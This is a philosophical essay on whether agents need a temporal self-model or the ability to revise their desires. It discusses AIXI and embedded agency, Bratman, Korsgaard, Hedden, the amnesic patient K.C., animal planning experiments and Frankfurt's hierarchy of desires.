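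A planner that could predict its own behaviour after the pill would compare 3 with 10 and refuse. After taking the pill a few times, a simple learner that recorded its total points after each choice would also refuse. An agent therefore doesn't need to predict its own behaviour to avoid the pill in the long run. That ability matters when the agent has to avoid the pill the first time, having learned of its effect another way, such as by watching a similar machine take it.

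### How much self-knowledge a planner can use

The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study a version that does this, which they call joint AIXI. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, its predictions can fail even in a world where each reward repeats the last action. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. Its predictive probabilities need not add up to one, but if they are rescaled to do so, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. Another version, reflective AIXI, avoids these problems by allowing agents to reason about machines as powerful as themselves, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

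Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show that agents which predict their own actions can also treat those actions as evidence about what other agents will do. In one example, two copies of an AI agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. However, a self-model alone doesn't determine what an agent should do. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice would cause, so an agent that followed their advice could know it was playing against its copy and still defect.

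An agent can also know too much about itself. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one that can take either five dollars or ten and is already certain that it will take the five. To work out what would happen if it took the ten, it might use the usual formula for conditional probability:

P(outcome | take ten) = P(outcome and take ten) / P(take ten) = 0/0

The result is undefined, so the agent cannot compare its options. To use this method, it has to treat its present choice as open, even if it can predict its later ones. It also cannot have a complete model of itself and its surroundings, since a model of the whole world in every detail would include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. A useful self-model is therefore partial. For example, someone visiting a new city plans her driving route but not her individual steps, which she trusts herself to manage when she gets there.

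Demski and Garrabrant are right that long-term plans often require an agent to predict how it will act later. But the bacterium is part of the world without having a self-model, so being part of the world doesn't in itself mean that an agent needs one. An agent can also predict what it will do later without thinking of the later agent as itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's future self is simply another part of its environment. In the game with the pill, the agent only needs to predict that whatever controls the machine next turn will press the left button.

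### Intentions as commitments

Michael Bratman's planning theory explains what an agent gains by deciding in advance. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention differs from a desire because it commits the agent and so limits later deliberation. Suppose that on Monday Larry decides to go to Gus at three on Thursday. He can then stop asking whether to go and think about how to get there. He also stops considering conflicting options, such as a dental appointment at the same time. He may reconsider if something important changes, but not merely because he thinks of something else to do that afternoon.

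Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to think, especially when they have to act, and because they need to coordinate what they do at different times and with one another. If Larry reopened every question each time it arose, neither he nor Gus could rely on him. Plans can help even when incomplete. For example, Larry can decide to go on Thursday and wait until then to choose a bus.

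Larry commits himself on Monday to doing something on Thursday, but a system could have stable commitments like this without a model of itself over time. A delivery robot might score its possible errands every minute. If two errands both score about five, small errors push the scores up and down, and the robot keeps turning round. If its designer adds one point to the score of whichever errand is under way, the robot will finish it unless something clearly better comes up. The robot can also use a list of booked times to rule out conflicting errands. It needs a record of what it has started and booked, but not a representation of itself as the one who started it.

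A defender of the requirement could say that the robot only imitates planning, because a real intention has the content "*I* will go". But a plan that only its owner can read doesn't have to specify whose plan it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that an agent's policies about which desires to treat as giving it reasons help to establish and support its identity over time. If that is right, having such policies is part of what makes someone a lasting agent, and need not depend on already having a model of oneself as one.

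An agent can also act over time without planning. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, takes the central feature of agency to be staying on course. In his example, wind may blow a ball off course when he kicks it towards his car, but if he walks to the car he will allow for the wind and go round any children in the way. He credits Candace Vogler with noticing that planning works well only where other people and institutions are fairly predictable and the planner has some resources in reserve. Planning may be futile for someone living in a failed state, or someone so poor that a small unexpected expense ruins every plan. In such conditions, an agent can sometimes manage better by doing more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly, though Millgram adds that such an agent may fall into addiction. If he is right, even planning is functionally necessary only in some conditions.

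### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

Christine Korsgaard makes a more ambitious argument for treating oneself as a lasting agent. She is responding to Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not a deep fact. According to Parfit, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on its territory. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument, but argues that we still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as the same agents over time.

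Korsgaard begins with unity at a single moment. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a person's brain, the halves can work separately in some experiments. If each half directed the limbs towards a different action, neither would achieve anything. They have to settle on one course of action because they share one body. Korsgaard finds another source of unity in deliberation. Someone choosing between her desires thinks of herself as something over and above them that decides which to act on, whatever is really going on in her brain.

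Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Careers and friendships make sense only over long periods, and even a trivial action takes the agent some way into the future. Someone who sees herself as carrying out a plan of life has to identify with her future to be who she is now. So Korsgaard thinks the idea of a "merely present self" has no clear content for an agent. She says that we are each one continuing person because we have one life to lead, not the other way round, as we usually assume. She compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting ways of resolving conflicts and planning together, rather than to a nation, which exists because of shared history.

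This is persuasive about people choosing a career, but it doesn't show that every agent must represent itself as lasting. A trivial action may extend only a second into the future. A rat can press a lever if its movement stays on course for that second, without thinking about the rat that will finish the press. Korsgaard's own examples suggest that coordination can be equally simple. When the left half of a divided brain turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. The tug coordinates the halves without either having to represent the pair as one agent. Korsgaard also describes an animal stalking her prey, aware of the prey's smell and of the grass bending under her feet. In a practical sense the animal knows exactly what she is doing, but Korsgaard thinks it would be odd to say that she is aware of doing it.

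Korsgaard's argument therefore supports a claim about deliberation over what sort of life to lead. A person who deliberates about this has to think of herself as someone who will be there to lead that life. An animal can pursue goals one after another, or even over several days, without asking what sort of life to lead.

### Velleman and self-understanding

David Velleman gives the self-model a more direct role in producing action. *Practical Reflection* (1989) opens with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know why, and stops until he can remember. Velleman takes this to show that people want to understand what they are doing while they do it. This desire gives someone who expects to do something an extra motive to do it, because doing something else would puzzle him. For Velleman, an intention is an expectation that tends to make itself true in this way.

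The same mechanism could keep a person's behaviour consistent over the years. Larry thinks of himself as one of Gus's regulars. If he found himself walking into a more fashionable salon, he would want to know why, and he might turn back if he had no explanation. His model of himself would help produce the behaviour it describes.

This is a plausible account of some human behaviour, but it is less plausible as a condition of acting at all. The man on Fifth Avenue had been walking for a purpose until he stopped, even if he had since forgotten it. A rat that pulls the chain for pellets doesn't have to find the action intelligible in the light of its character. Velleman can reply that his account covers only full-blooded action, which he distinguishes from mere activity. In a 1992 paper, he argued that the standard causal theory leaves the agent out of such action, and that the desire to act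 in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele objects that a desire cannot be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires don't. Mele adds that the causal theory is meant to explain intentional action in general, not its most refined form. This second point applies equally to self-understanding, which ordinary intentional agency need not require even if the best human actions do.

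### Rational agents without a lasting self

Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) challenges the idea that even rational agents have to treat themselves as lasting over time. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for someone to believe or do at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. On this view, someone's beliefs about the attitudes they had yesterday or will have tomorrow matter in the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

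Cases of duplication make this view attractive. Suppose Larry steps into a machine on Wednesday and two men step out, each of whom remembers deciding on Monday to visit Gus. If the decision binds only the person who made it, we must find out which of the two, if either, is Larry before we can say what it is rational for each to do. It seems more sensible to say that each should consider what he now believes and wants. Monday's decision still matters, but only because it is evidence, like a friend's advice, that the visit is a good idea, and because the booking means Gus is expecting someone.

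The most serious worry about this view concerns people who keep changing their minds. Someone might start a novel, give it up for the piano a month later and then give up the piano for Greek, with good reasons each time, and never finish anything. Her life as a whole seems to go wrong although she is never irrational at any moment. Hedden can compare her to a group in a prisoner's dilemma, whose members each choose rationally but together do badly. Korsgaard would answer that the comparison wrongly treats each temporary self as having separate reasons, because many of a person's present reasons already come from projects that extend into the future. But a project can extend into the future without being about oneself. A mason who wants a cathedral to be finished in a century can work towards that today without expecting to see it.

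Hedden's theory undermines the argument that a rational agent *must* regard its past and future selves as itself, because it gives a coherent account of rationality without that requirement. The theory is about rational norms, not psychology, and it doesn't deny that people have models of themselves over time or that predicting one's later behaviour is useful.

Galen Strawson claims that some people live without a strong sense of a lasting self. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he distinguishes Diachronic people, who think of the self they are now as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, from Episodic people, who don't. He counts himself among the Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. If he is right about himself, a person can write books and keep appointments without such a sense.

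The evidence is mostly introspective, and people may differ more in how they describe their experience than in the experience itself. Strawson still knows that he is a human being with a past and a future, and that he was the human being who fell out of the boat. That knowledge is a temporal self-model in the sense that matters here, so his case counts against the need for the feeling he lacks but not against the need for the model. A person who had also lost much of that knowledge would be a better test, and the amnesic patient K.C. comes closer to this.

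### Plans outside the head

With a written plan, someone could also act over time without a temporal self-model. Suppose Larry writes "haircut, Gus, Thursday at three" on a calendar and forgets about it. On Thursday he reads the entry and goes. If he lives alone, he could do this by following the rule "do what's on the calendar", without representing himself as the person who wrote it. If he shares the calendar with his sister, he has to know which entries are for him, but putting his name beside them would be enough. He would need to know that he is Larry, but he wouldn't need to represent himself at any earlier time. If Gus's shop is shut, Larry will need to know what the haircut was for, but the note could include "before Saturday's wedding".

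One person can carry out a plan that another person made. For example, a night nurse can give a patient medicine because the day nurse wrote the dose on a chart. Korsgaard allows that groups of people can form agents, so she could reply that the agent here is the ward, which lasts through both shifts. But the chart represents the patient and the medicine, and it doesn't have to represent the ward. So if the ward is an agent, it can act over time without a model of itself in its plan.

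A standing commitment can keep a plan going without repeated self-prediction. Larry might arrange for his bank to move 50 dollars into a savings account every month. If he did this because he expected to spend the money otherwise, he used a self-model to set up the arrangement, but the transfers continue even if he never thinks about himself again. Someone else could also have set up the arrangement for him. So even if making a plan requires self-prediction, not every later step does, and whoever carries out the plan may never need it.

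Some actions require a temporal self-model. Millgram quotes Nietzsche's description of the person with the right to make promises, who can be relied on to keep them despite accidents. If a note reads "Larry owes Gus ten dollars", anyone could hand over the money, but Larry can repay it as his own debt only if he takes himself to be the one who borrowed it. A temporal self-model is constitutively necessary for repaying one's own debt, or for apologising for what one did last week, because representing the earlier act as one's own is part of what these actions are. Finishing a job one began last week doesn't involve that thought, even if most people who do so have it.

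## What do amnesia and animal planning show about self-models?

Someone who repays her own debt has to think of herself as the person who borrowed the money, but she may not have to remember borrowing it. Most people both know facts about their past and remember parts of it, so it is hard to tell which they rely on when they act over time. Some people with amnesia have lost the memories but kept much of the knowledge. Animals that prepare for the next day are a different test case, because they may do so without any knowledge of themselves over time.

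### Remembering the past and imagining the future

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of particular events as one experienced them, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. If Larry can recall the afternoon when Gus nicked his ear, he has an episodic memory of it. His knowledge of when he was born is semantic.

Endel Tulving, who drew this distinction in 1972, thought that episodic memory involves an awareness of oneself as existing through time. In 1985 he suggested that people also need it to imagine their own futures. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis developed this idea, which they called "mental time travel". On their view, remembering and imagining are two uses of one ability, which evolved because it helps people prepare for the future. If they are right, someone who loses episodic memory also loses the ability to imagine their future, and might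 be unable to act for the sake of anything beyond the present.

Kwan's dissertation, *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (2015), reviews the evidence that remembering and imagining events depend on a shared ability. Brain scans show that both activate many of the same regions, including the hippocampus, and people with damage to the hippocampus usually do badly at both. But both tasks also require putting together a detailed scene, and this may be what the patients find difficult. When Lars Nyberg and his colleagues asked healthy people to imagine the same short, familiar walk in the past, the present or the future, thinking about the past or future activated several brain regions, but not the hippocampus.

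### What K.C. lost and kept

The case of K.C. did most to suggest a link between remembering the past and imagining the future. He suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) reports that afterwards he could not recall a single specific event from his past. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. didn't know and described his state of mind as "blank". He compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room.

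But K.C. still knew a great deal about himself. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that he knew when he was born, that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. They asked him to place 15 events from his life on a timeline, and he put 10 in the right order. He no longer knew about four of the other five, such as having his hair permed. He tended to place events too close to the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

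He also understood how the past differs from the future. He said he could change the future "by doing different things" but could not change the past, and that nobody who had committed a murder could undo it. So he could think of the future as open even though he could not picture any particular version of it.

Before the accident he had been a daredevil who worked for rock bands, but afterwards he became calm and quiet. When researchers asked him to describe his personality, he accurately described the new one. He must have learned this after the accident, when he could no longer remember the occasions on which he had behaved that way.

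### Sooner or later rewards

People usually value a reward less if they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this temporal discounting and often describe it with the formula

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* after a delay *D*, and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. If *k* is 0.1 per month, $2,000 in ten months is worth $1,000 now. Someone who lived only in the present should have a very high *k* and almost always take the money now. Someone to whom time meant nothing should always choose the larger amount.

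In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) compared how K.C. and 18 healthy people valued delayed rewards. K.C. valued rewards less the longer they were delayed, and his discounting rate was within the healthy participants' range.

Kwan's dissertation describes the procedure in more detail, as used with six patients, including K.C., and 20 controls. Each person made hypothetical choices between money now and either $100 or $2,000 after one of seven delays, from a week to ten years. For each delay, the first choice was between the full amount later and half of it now. The immediate amount then went down if the person had taken it and up if they had chosen to wait. After six choices, it was close to the amount the person valued as much as the delayed reward. On a measure where higher scores mean shallower discounting, K.C. was at the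 50th percentile for the $100 reward and the 63rd for the $2,000 reward. All six patients scored between the 25th and 81st percentiles.

Kwan also asked the patients how they had decided. One, who had a relevant professional background, said he had estimated inflation and interest rates. K.C. said he relied on a gut feeling. He couldn't imagine how he would spend the money and supposed he would put it in the bank. People can therefore value future money normally without imagining themselves enjoying it.

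### Are people with amnesia stuck in the present?

Craver and his co-authors use these results to argue against the common description of such patients as trapped in a permanent present. They think this description relies on a shift in the meaning of "temporal consciousness". If the phrase means reliving past events and imagining future ones in detail, K.C. lacked it. But other writers use it to include knowing that one has a past and a future, or caring about the future, which K.C. still did. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and scored high for interest in the future.

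They also argue that he was sensitive to the possibility of regret, but the evidence is weaker. In the Allais paradox, people tend to choose a certain gain over a gamble with a better average payoff, then switch to the gamble when the chance of winning is cut by the same proportion in both options. One explanation is that they expect to regret giving up a certainty. K.C. showed the usual pattern. However, people may instead give extra weight to certainty, in which case his choices aren't evidence about regret.

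A more serious limitation of the money study is that nobody had to wait. A person may know that ten years is a long time and answer accordingly. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, gave seven patients with amnesia and 16 controls a task with real delays. On each trial, participants could see a photograph immediately with thick black lines across it, or wait one to 25 seconds to see all of it. The experimenters varied how much of the photograph the lines covered, to find out how much of it a person would give up to avoid each delay.

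As the delay grew, the controls became much more willing to accept a partly covered picture, while most of the patients kept choosing to wait for the full one. Within the range of delays, the full picture lost at least half its value for 13 of the 16 controls but only two of the seven patients. The patients enjoyed the photographs as much as the controls did and made normal choices about hypothetical money.

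This is good evidence that damage of this kind can disrupt some decisions about the future, though the group was small and several patients had damage outside the hippocampus. Patt and colleagues suggest that the patients could not combine their experiences of waiting and of the reward to form a new value. But the patients were too willing to wait, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they lived in a permanent present.

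Researchers have also tested whether imagining the future can change a choice. Healthy people become more patient if an experimenter reminds them of an event they expect, such as a birthday party. Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, found that such reminders could still influence people with amnesia. But in a 2015 study, Daniela Palombo and her colleagues found an impairment when the task required imagining the future. Even if Palombo's result is the better guide, it shows only that imagining the future in detail can change how much someone values it. A person who can't do this may still care about the future.

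### What episodic memory might be for

If K.C. could manage so much with facts alone, it is unclear what episodic memory adds. The psychologist Stanley Klein has argued that semantic memory could in principle supply the same content. Rappe and Werning (2024), in *Episodic memory in causal reasoning about singular events*, reply that people need episodic memory to work out the cause of a single unusual event. In their example, someone always drives to work through the city centre, but one day roadworks make her late. After years of good journeys, one delay hardly changes the average, so the usual route still looks best. To work out why she was late, she needs to recall that morning, imagine it without the roadworks and ask whether she would have arrived on time.

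This is counterfactual reasoning about the past, the third rung of Pearl's ladder, and episodic memory probably helps with it. However, the driver could choose another road the next day without it. She only has to know that the usual road is closed, which a colleague could have told her. So the example is better evidence that episodic memory helps people find causes than that they need it to plan.

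It is also uncertain whether K.C. lost a capacity specifically concerned with himself. He could recognise details from fairy tales and Bible stories but had trouble combining them into a rich narrative. Since these stories were not about him, this suggests a general difficulty with building scenes. The patient S.G., whose amnesia followed a cardiac arrest, seems to have had a narrower problem. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2017) reports that he could not imagine events in his own future but could imagine fictitious events unrelated to him. The two patients may have lost different things, so we cannot generalise from either of them to every agent who cannot imagine a personal future.

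The main limitation of all these cases is that the patients kept some knowledge of themselves. K.C. didn't have episodic memory, but he did have a temporal self-model, since he knew that he was a particular person with a past and a future. His case can refute the claim that such a model must consist of memories one can relive, but it can't show that he would have managed without the model. People who have had poor episodic memory since childhood are useful cases because they could not have built their self-knowledge from a normal store of memories. However, they usually keep some memories, and they too know facts about themselves.

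### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

Animals might do without this factual self-knowledge as well. Suddendorf and Corballis defended the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, that only humans can act to meet a future need that conflicts with what they want now. On this hypothesis, a wolf that has just eaten would not prepare for tomorrow's hunger. Storing food is not enough to refute the hypothesis, because an animal might have an inherited urge to store whatever it doesn't eat.

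In 2007, Caroline Raby and her colleagues tested western scrub jays, which hide food. In one experiment, the jays learned that they would get breakfast after a night in one compartment but not after a night in another. When they could store food in the evening, they put more in the compartment without breakfast. *Episodic memory in animals?*, a 2025 review, describes a second design, in which one compartment supplied peanuts in the morning and the other kibble. The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that didn't supply it. Raby and her colleagues concluded that the birds were planning for the next day, regardless of what they wanted that evening.

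Later experiments separated present and future wants more clearly by first letting a bird eat its fill of one food, as in the devaluation tests on rats. Suppose a jay has had enough peanuts, can then store peanuts or raisins, and always gets plenty of raisins just before it returns to its store. If it follows its present preference, it will store raisins, but it will want peanuts when it returns. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review of crows and their relatives, such experiments suggest that Eurasian jays can store what they will want later.

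The evidence across species is mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, counts the jay results as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but also reports that Canada jays did not store more food in places where they could expect no breakfast. In another kind of test of planning against a present desire, squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques failed.

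A less demanding explanation is that the scrub jays may follow a rule such as "store more of a food where you have seldom found it", without considering the next morning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) compared this rule with planning based on memories of past events, in a setup where the two predicted different patterns. The Eurasian jays fitted neither prediction, because they spread their food about evenly between the places. This result makes the behaviour look less dependable, but it doesn't show that the rule explains the earlier findings.

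### Apes and ravens that save tools

Tulving proposed another test of foresight, now called the spoon test. In his example, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she goes to bed holding one. An animal passes if it collects a tool in one place to use later in another.

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools before it had to leave the room. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back when they could use it, in some tests after a night away. *Why might animals remember?*, a 2024 review, describes a related study in which chimpanzees and orangutans sometimes preferred the tool to food they could eat immediately.

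Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath obtained similar results with ravens in 2017. The birds had learned to use a stone to open a box and to exchange a token with a person for food. When the box or the person was absent, they chose the stone or the token over useless objects and kept it for later, sometimes until the next day. They often turned down a small piece of food to get the stone or the token.

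These experiments test preparation over long delays, but they are weaker tests of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis than the jay experiments. An ape that chooses a tool may already want the food it will get the next day. It has to act without an immediate reward, but it doesn't have to anticipate a need it doesn't have yet.

### Could associative learning explain the planning?

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that neither the apes nor the ravens need have thought about the future at all. His computer simulations of the two experiments used a model of learning in which an object that regularly leads to a reward becomes rewarding in itself. A simplified version extends the rule for updating a rat's stored values, so that a situation *S* gains value *w* from the situation that follows it as well as from food:

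*w*(*S*) ← *w*(*S*) + α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *S*′ is the next situation, *u* is the value of any food in it, and α works as before. Suppose that α is 0.5, the food is worth 1, and a raven sees the stone, then stands at the box with it, and then eats.

| Training trial | Value of the stone | Value of being at the box with the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
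| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Value passes backwards from the food to the box and from the box to the stone. A raven then offered the stone or a scrap of food worth 0.3 will take the scrap after two trials but the stone after three. It makes no difference whether the box will return in a minute or the next morning, because the raven already values the stone.

Simulated animals of this kind behaved much as the real ones had, and Lind concludes that we cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation. Researchers more sympathetic to animal foresight have acknowledged the same problem. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and later exchanged it for food, but acknowledges that they may have chosen it only because training had so often rewarded them for using it.

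One answer is to vary which tool works. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows one of several food apparatuses, each requiring a different tool. They offered the crows five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that suited the apparatus they had just seen and left others that had been useful before. This rules out the simplest associative account, in which each tool has a single stored value. But a crow could still succeed by associative learning if it stored values for combinations, such as "hook after seeing the tube", and could remember the tube for five minutes.

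The jays are harder to explain in this way. If the compartment without breakfast had acquired a low value, a bird guided only by that value should have avoided it, but the scrub jays put more food there. Raby and colleagues also report that they had not rewarded the birds extensively for doing so. An inherited rule for distributing food could explain the result, but that is a different hypothesis from Lind's and needs its own evidence.

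Lind also supports his case by citing artificial systems that learn by association and beat people at chess. But the best-known of these, such as AlphaZero, combine learned values with a search through possible future moves, so their success doesn't show what learned values can do alone.

### Which kind of self-model is still a candidate?

The dispute about animal minds matters less for the self-model requirement than for the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Lind's simulated animals save a tool for later without representing themselves in the past or future. So saving a tool in these experiments does not require a temporal self-model, even if real ravens have one and use it. A jay that does foresee the next morning might represent only an empty compartment and a hungry bird, without representing that bird as the one now storing the food. None of the experiments tests whether an animal makes that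 connection.

K.C.'s case limits the requirement in another way. He could not remember what he had done the week before, but he knew that he had been alive then. When asked what people might do if they regretted something, he answered that they might "try to make it right". If someone he trusted had told him that he had broken a neighbour's window, he could have accepted that he did it and apologised, as anyone might for something they did at the age of three and don't remember. Apologising requires knowledge of oneself as a lasting individual, which a person can have without being able to recall any day of their life.

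## Must an agent be able to evaluate and revise its own desires?

Someone who apologises for losing his temper may also wish that he didn't lose it so easily. He then wants different desires. Many philosophers think that the ability to want different desires distinguishes people from other animals, and some of their arguments make it look necessary for acting at all.

Most later work on the subject starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) with two papers responding to it, one by Charles Taylor and one by himself.

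### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as a desire to get a haircut. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves someone to act, or would move him if he acted. This differs from an intention, since a man may intend to spend the evening working but go to the pub because his desire for company is stronger.

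Some second-order desires are desires to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to desire the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. Frankfurt therefore singles out second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be his will, the desire that moves him to act. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has a second-order volition. To want this, he must already have some desire to concentrate, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug.

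Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. In his sense of the word, members of another species could be persons and some humans might not be. He uses "wanton" for an agent that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, and he counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. A creature whose only second-order desires were like the doctor's would also be a wanton, though Frankfurt concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary not to call such a creature a person.

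### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the distinction with drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist. The wanton addict may also want not to take the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded.

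| Addict | Which desire does he want to act on? | Does he take the drug? | Is his will free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to refrain | Yes | No |
| Wanton | He has no preference | Yes | No |
| Willing | The desire for the drug | Yes | No |

For Frankfurt, someone's will is free if he is free to have the will he wants. None of the three addicts meets this condition, because they would act on their craving no matter which desire they wanted to act on.

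The wanton addict is still an agent. If the drug is hard to get, he can work out who might sell it, how to pay and when to go. Frankfurt says that a wanton may have rational faculties "of a high order" and may deliberate about how to get what he wants, but doesn't consider whether his desires are worth having. Frankfurt defines wantons as agents of a certain kind, so his account can't imply that agency requires second-order volitions. In Sebo's terms, the wanton has intentional agency but lacks part of rational agency.

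The unwilling addict can evaluate his desire but not change it. *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) compares him with a reformed addict, who also wanted to stop acting on the craving and has succeeded. The paper proposes reserving the term "second-order volition" for second-order desires that succeed in this way. The distinction is useful, but it would be a bad basis for defining persons. An addict with no other second-order volitions would stop being a person each time he gave in to the craving, even though he minds giving in as much as ever. Even the reformed addict may crave the drug every day, since he has changed which desire he acts on without getting rid of the craving.

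Frankfurt also uses "evaluation" in a fairly weak sense. He says in a footnote that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. Someone could decide on a whim that he wants to be ruled by ambition. Frankfurt thinks that only a being with reason can form a second-order volition, but forming one does not require assessing a desire in the light of reasons, as rational agency does.

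### Where the hierarchy gets its authority

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks why a second-order volition, which is just another desire, should represent the person's own position. The addict's wish not to be ruled by his craving adds a desire to the conflict, but nothing yet makes that desire more truly his than the craving. A person could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them won.

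If a desire can become someone's own only through a higher desire that is already his own, a second-order volition needs a third-order volition to endorse it, the third-order volition needs a fourth-order one, and so on. No finite number of levels is enough, because the top level always lacks an endorsement.

Frankfurt saw this problem and replied that someone who identifies "decisively" with a desire has no further question to answer, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson thinks this reply either arbitrarily refuses to let the series continue or concedes that commitment, rather than higher-order desire, is what matters. In that case, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action without forming any desire about his desires. Norris (2010) raises a related difficulty in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*. If a commitment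 stops the series because it is no longer open to criticism, it is hard to see how the person remains free with respect to it.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures twice can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that a third check would give the same total. This is a good answer to the charge that the series has to go on for ever, but it also supports Watson's case. Confidence in a sum is reasonable because there is a correct total. If confidence in a desire is reasonable in the same way, the person must have some ground for thinking the desire worth acting on, and that ground, rather than the number of levels, gives the desire its authority.

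### Wanting and valuing

Watson's own account distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, even though he sees nothing in favour of doing so. A person's values, in Watson's sense, are the aims and principles they would defend, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good life. Watson holds that a person acts freely to the extent that these values determine what they do.

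An attitude that someone expresses in moral language is not always one of their values. A woman who grew up hearing that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage. Watson attributes her aversion to her upbringing and does not count it among her values. Values are also not always opposed to appetite. People value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and many would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced meals.

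People usually evaluate courses of action rather than their own desires. They ask which action is most worthwhile, then want the corresponding desire to move them. On this view, second-order volitions generally follow from that assessment. When Larry asks whether it matters what people he dislikes think of his hair, he is thinking about those people and their opinions. He can conclude that it doesn't matter, and care less as a result, without asking anything about his desire. If that is right, rational agency requires the ability to assess the things one desires, but not necessarily a hierarchy of desires.

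Velleman objects that people can feel as detached from their values as from their cravings. Watson accepts that people can reject any particular value but argues that they can do so only from the standpoint of other values they still hold. They can't step back from all their values at once, because they would have none left to judge by. This explains why the series of endorsements need not continue forever. It doesn't show that every agent has such a standpoint, and Watson suggests that animals have only appetites and perhaps passions.

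### Taylor's demand for evaluation by worth

In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), Charles Taylor argues that Frankfurt's idea of evaluating desires covers two different activities. In weak evaluation, a person compares options by how much he wants them. For example, a hungry person may put off lunch so that he can swim now and eat later. In strong evaluation, he judges the worth of the desires themselves, as noble or base, courageous or cowardly.

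Suppose someone eats too much cake. He might decide to stop because cake raises his cholesterol and will keep him from other things he enjoys. If a pill removed these effects, he would have no reason to stop. He might instead see his overeating as degrading and want to be a person who controls his appetites, in which case the pill wouldn't solve his problem. The alternatives conflict for different reasons in the two cases. Swimming and eating conflict only when there isn't time for both, but a person can't live courageously while giving in to every cowardly impulse, because resisting such impulses is part of courage.

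Taylor calls someone who only compares amounts of satisfaction a "simple weigher". He allows that a simple weigher has reflection, evaluation and will, but thinks he lacks the depth we expect of a person. A simple weigher who gives up cake to protect his arteries is still acting. So Taylor's argument, like Frankfurt's, concerns what makes someone a person.

His division also leaves out some reasonable ways of assessing a desire. The woman who finds no justification for her aversion to divorce has judged the aversion unfounded. She need not think it base, and she isn't just counting satisfactions. The capacity to assess desires in light of reasons is therefore broader than strong evaluation.

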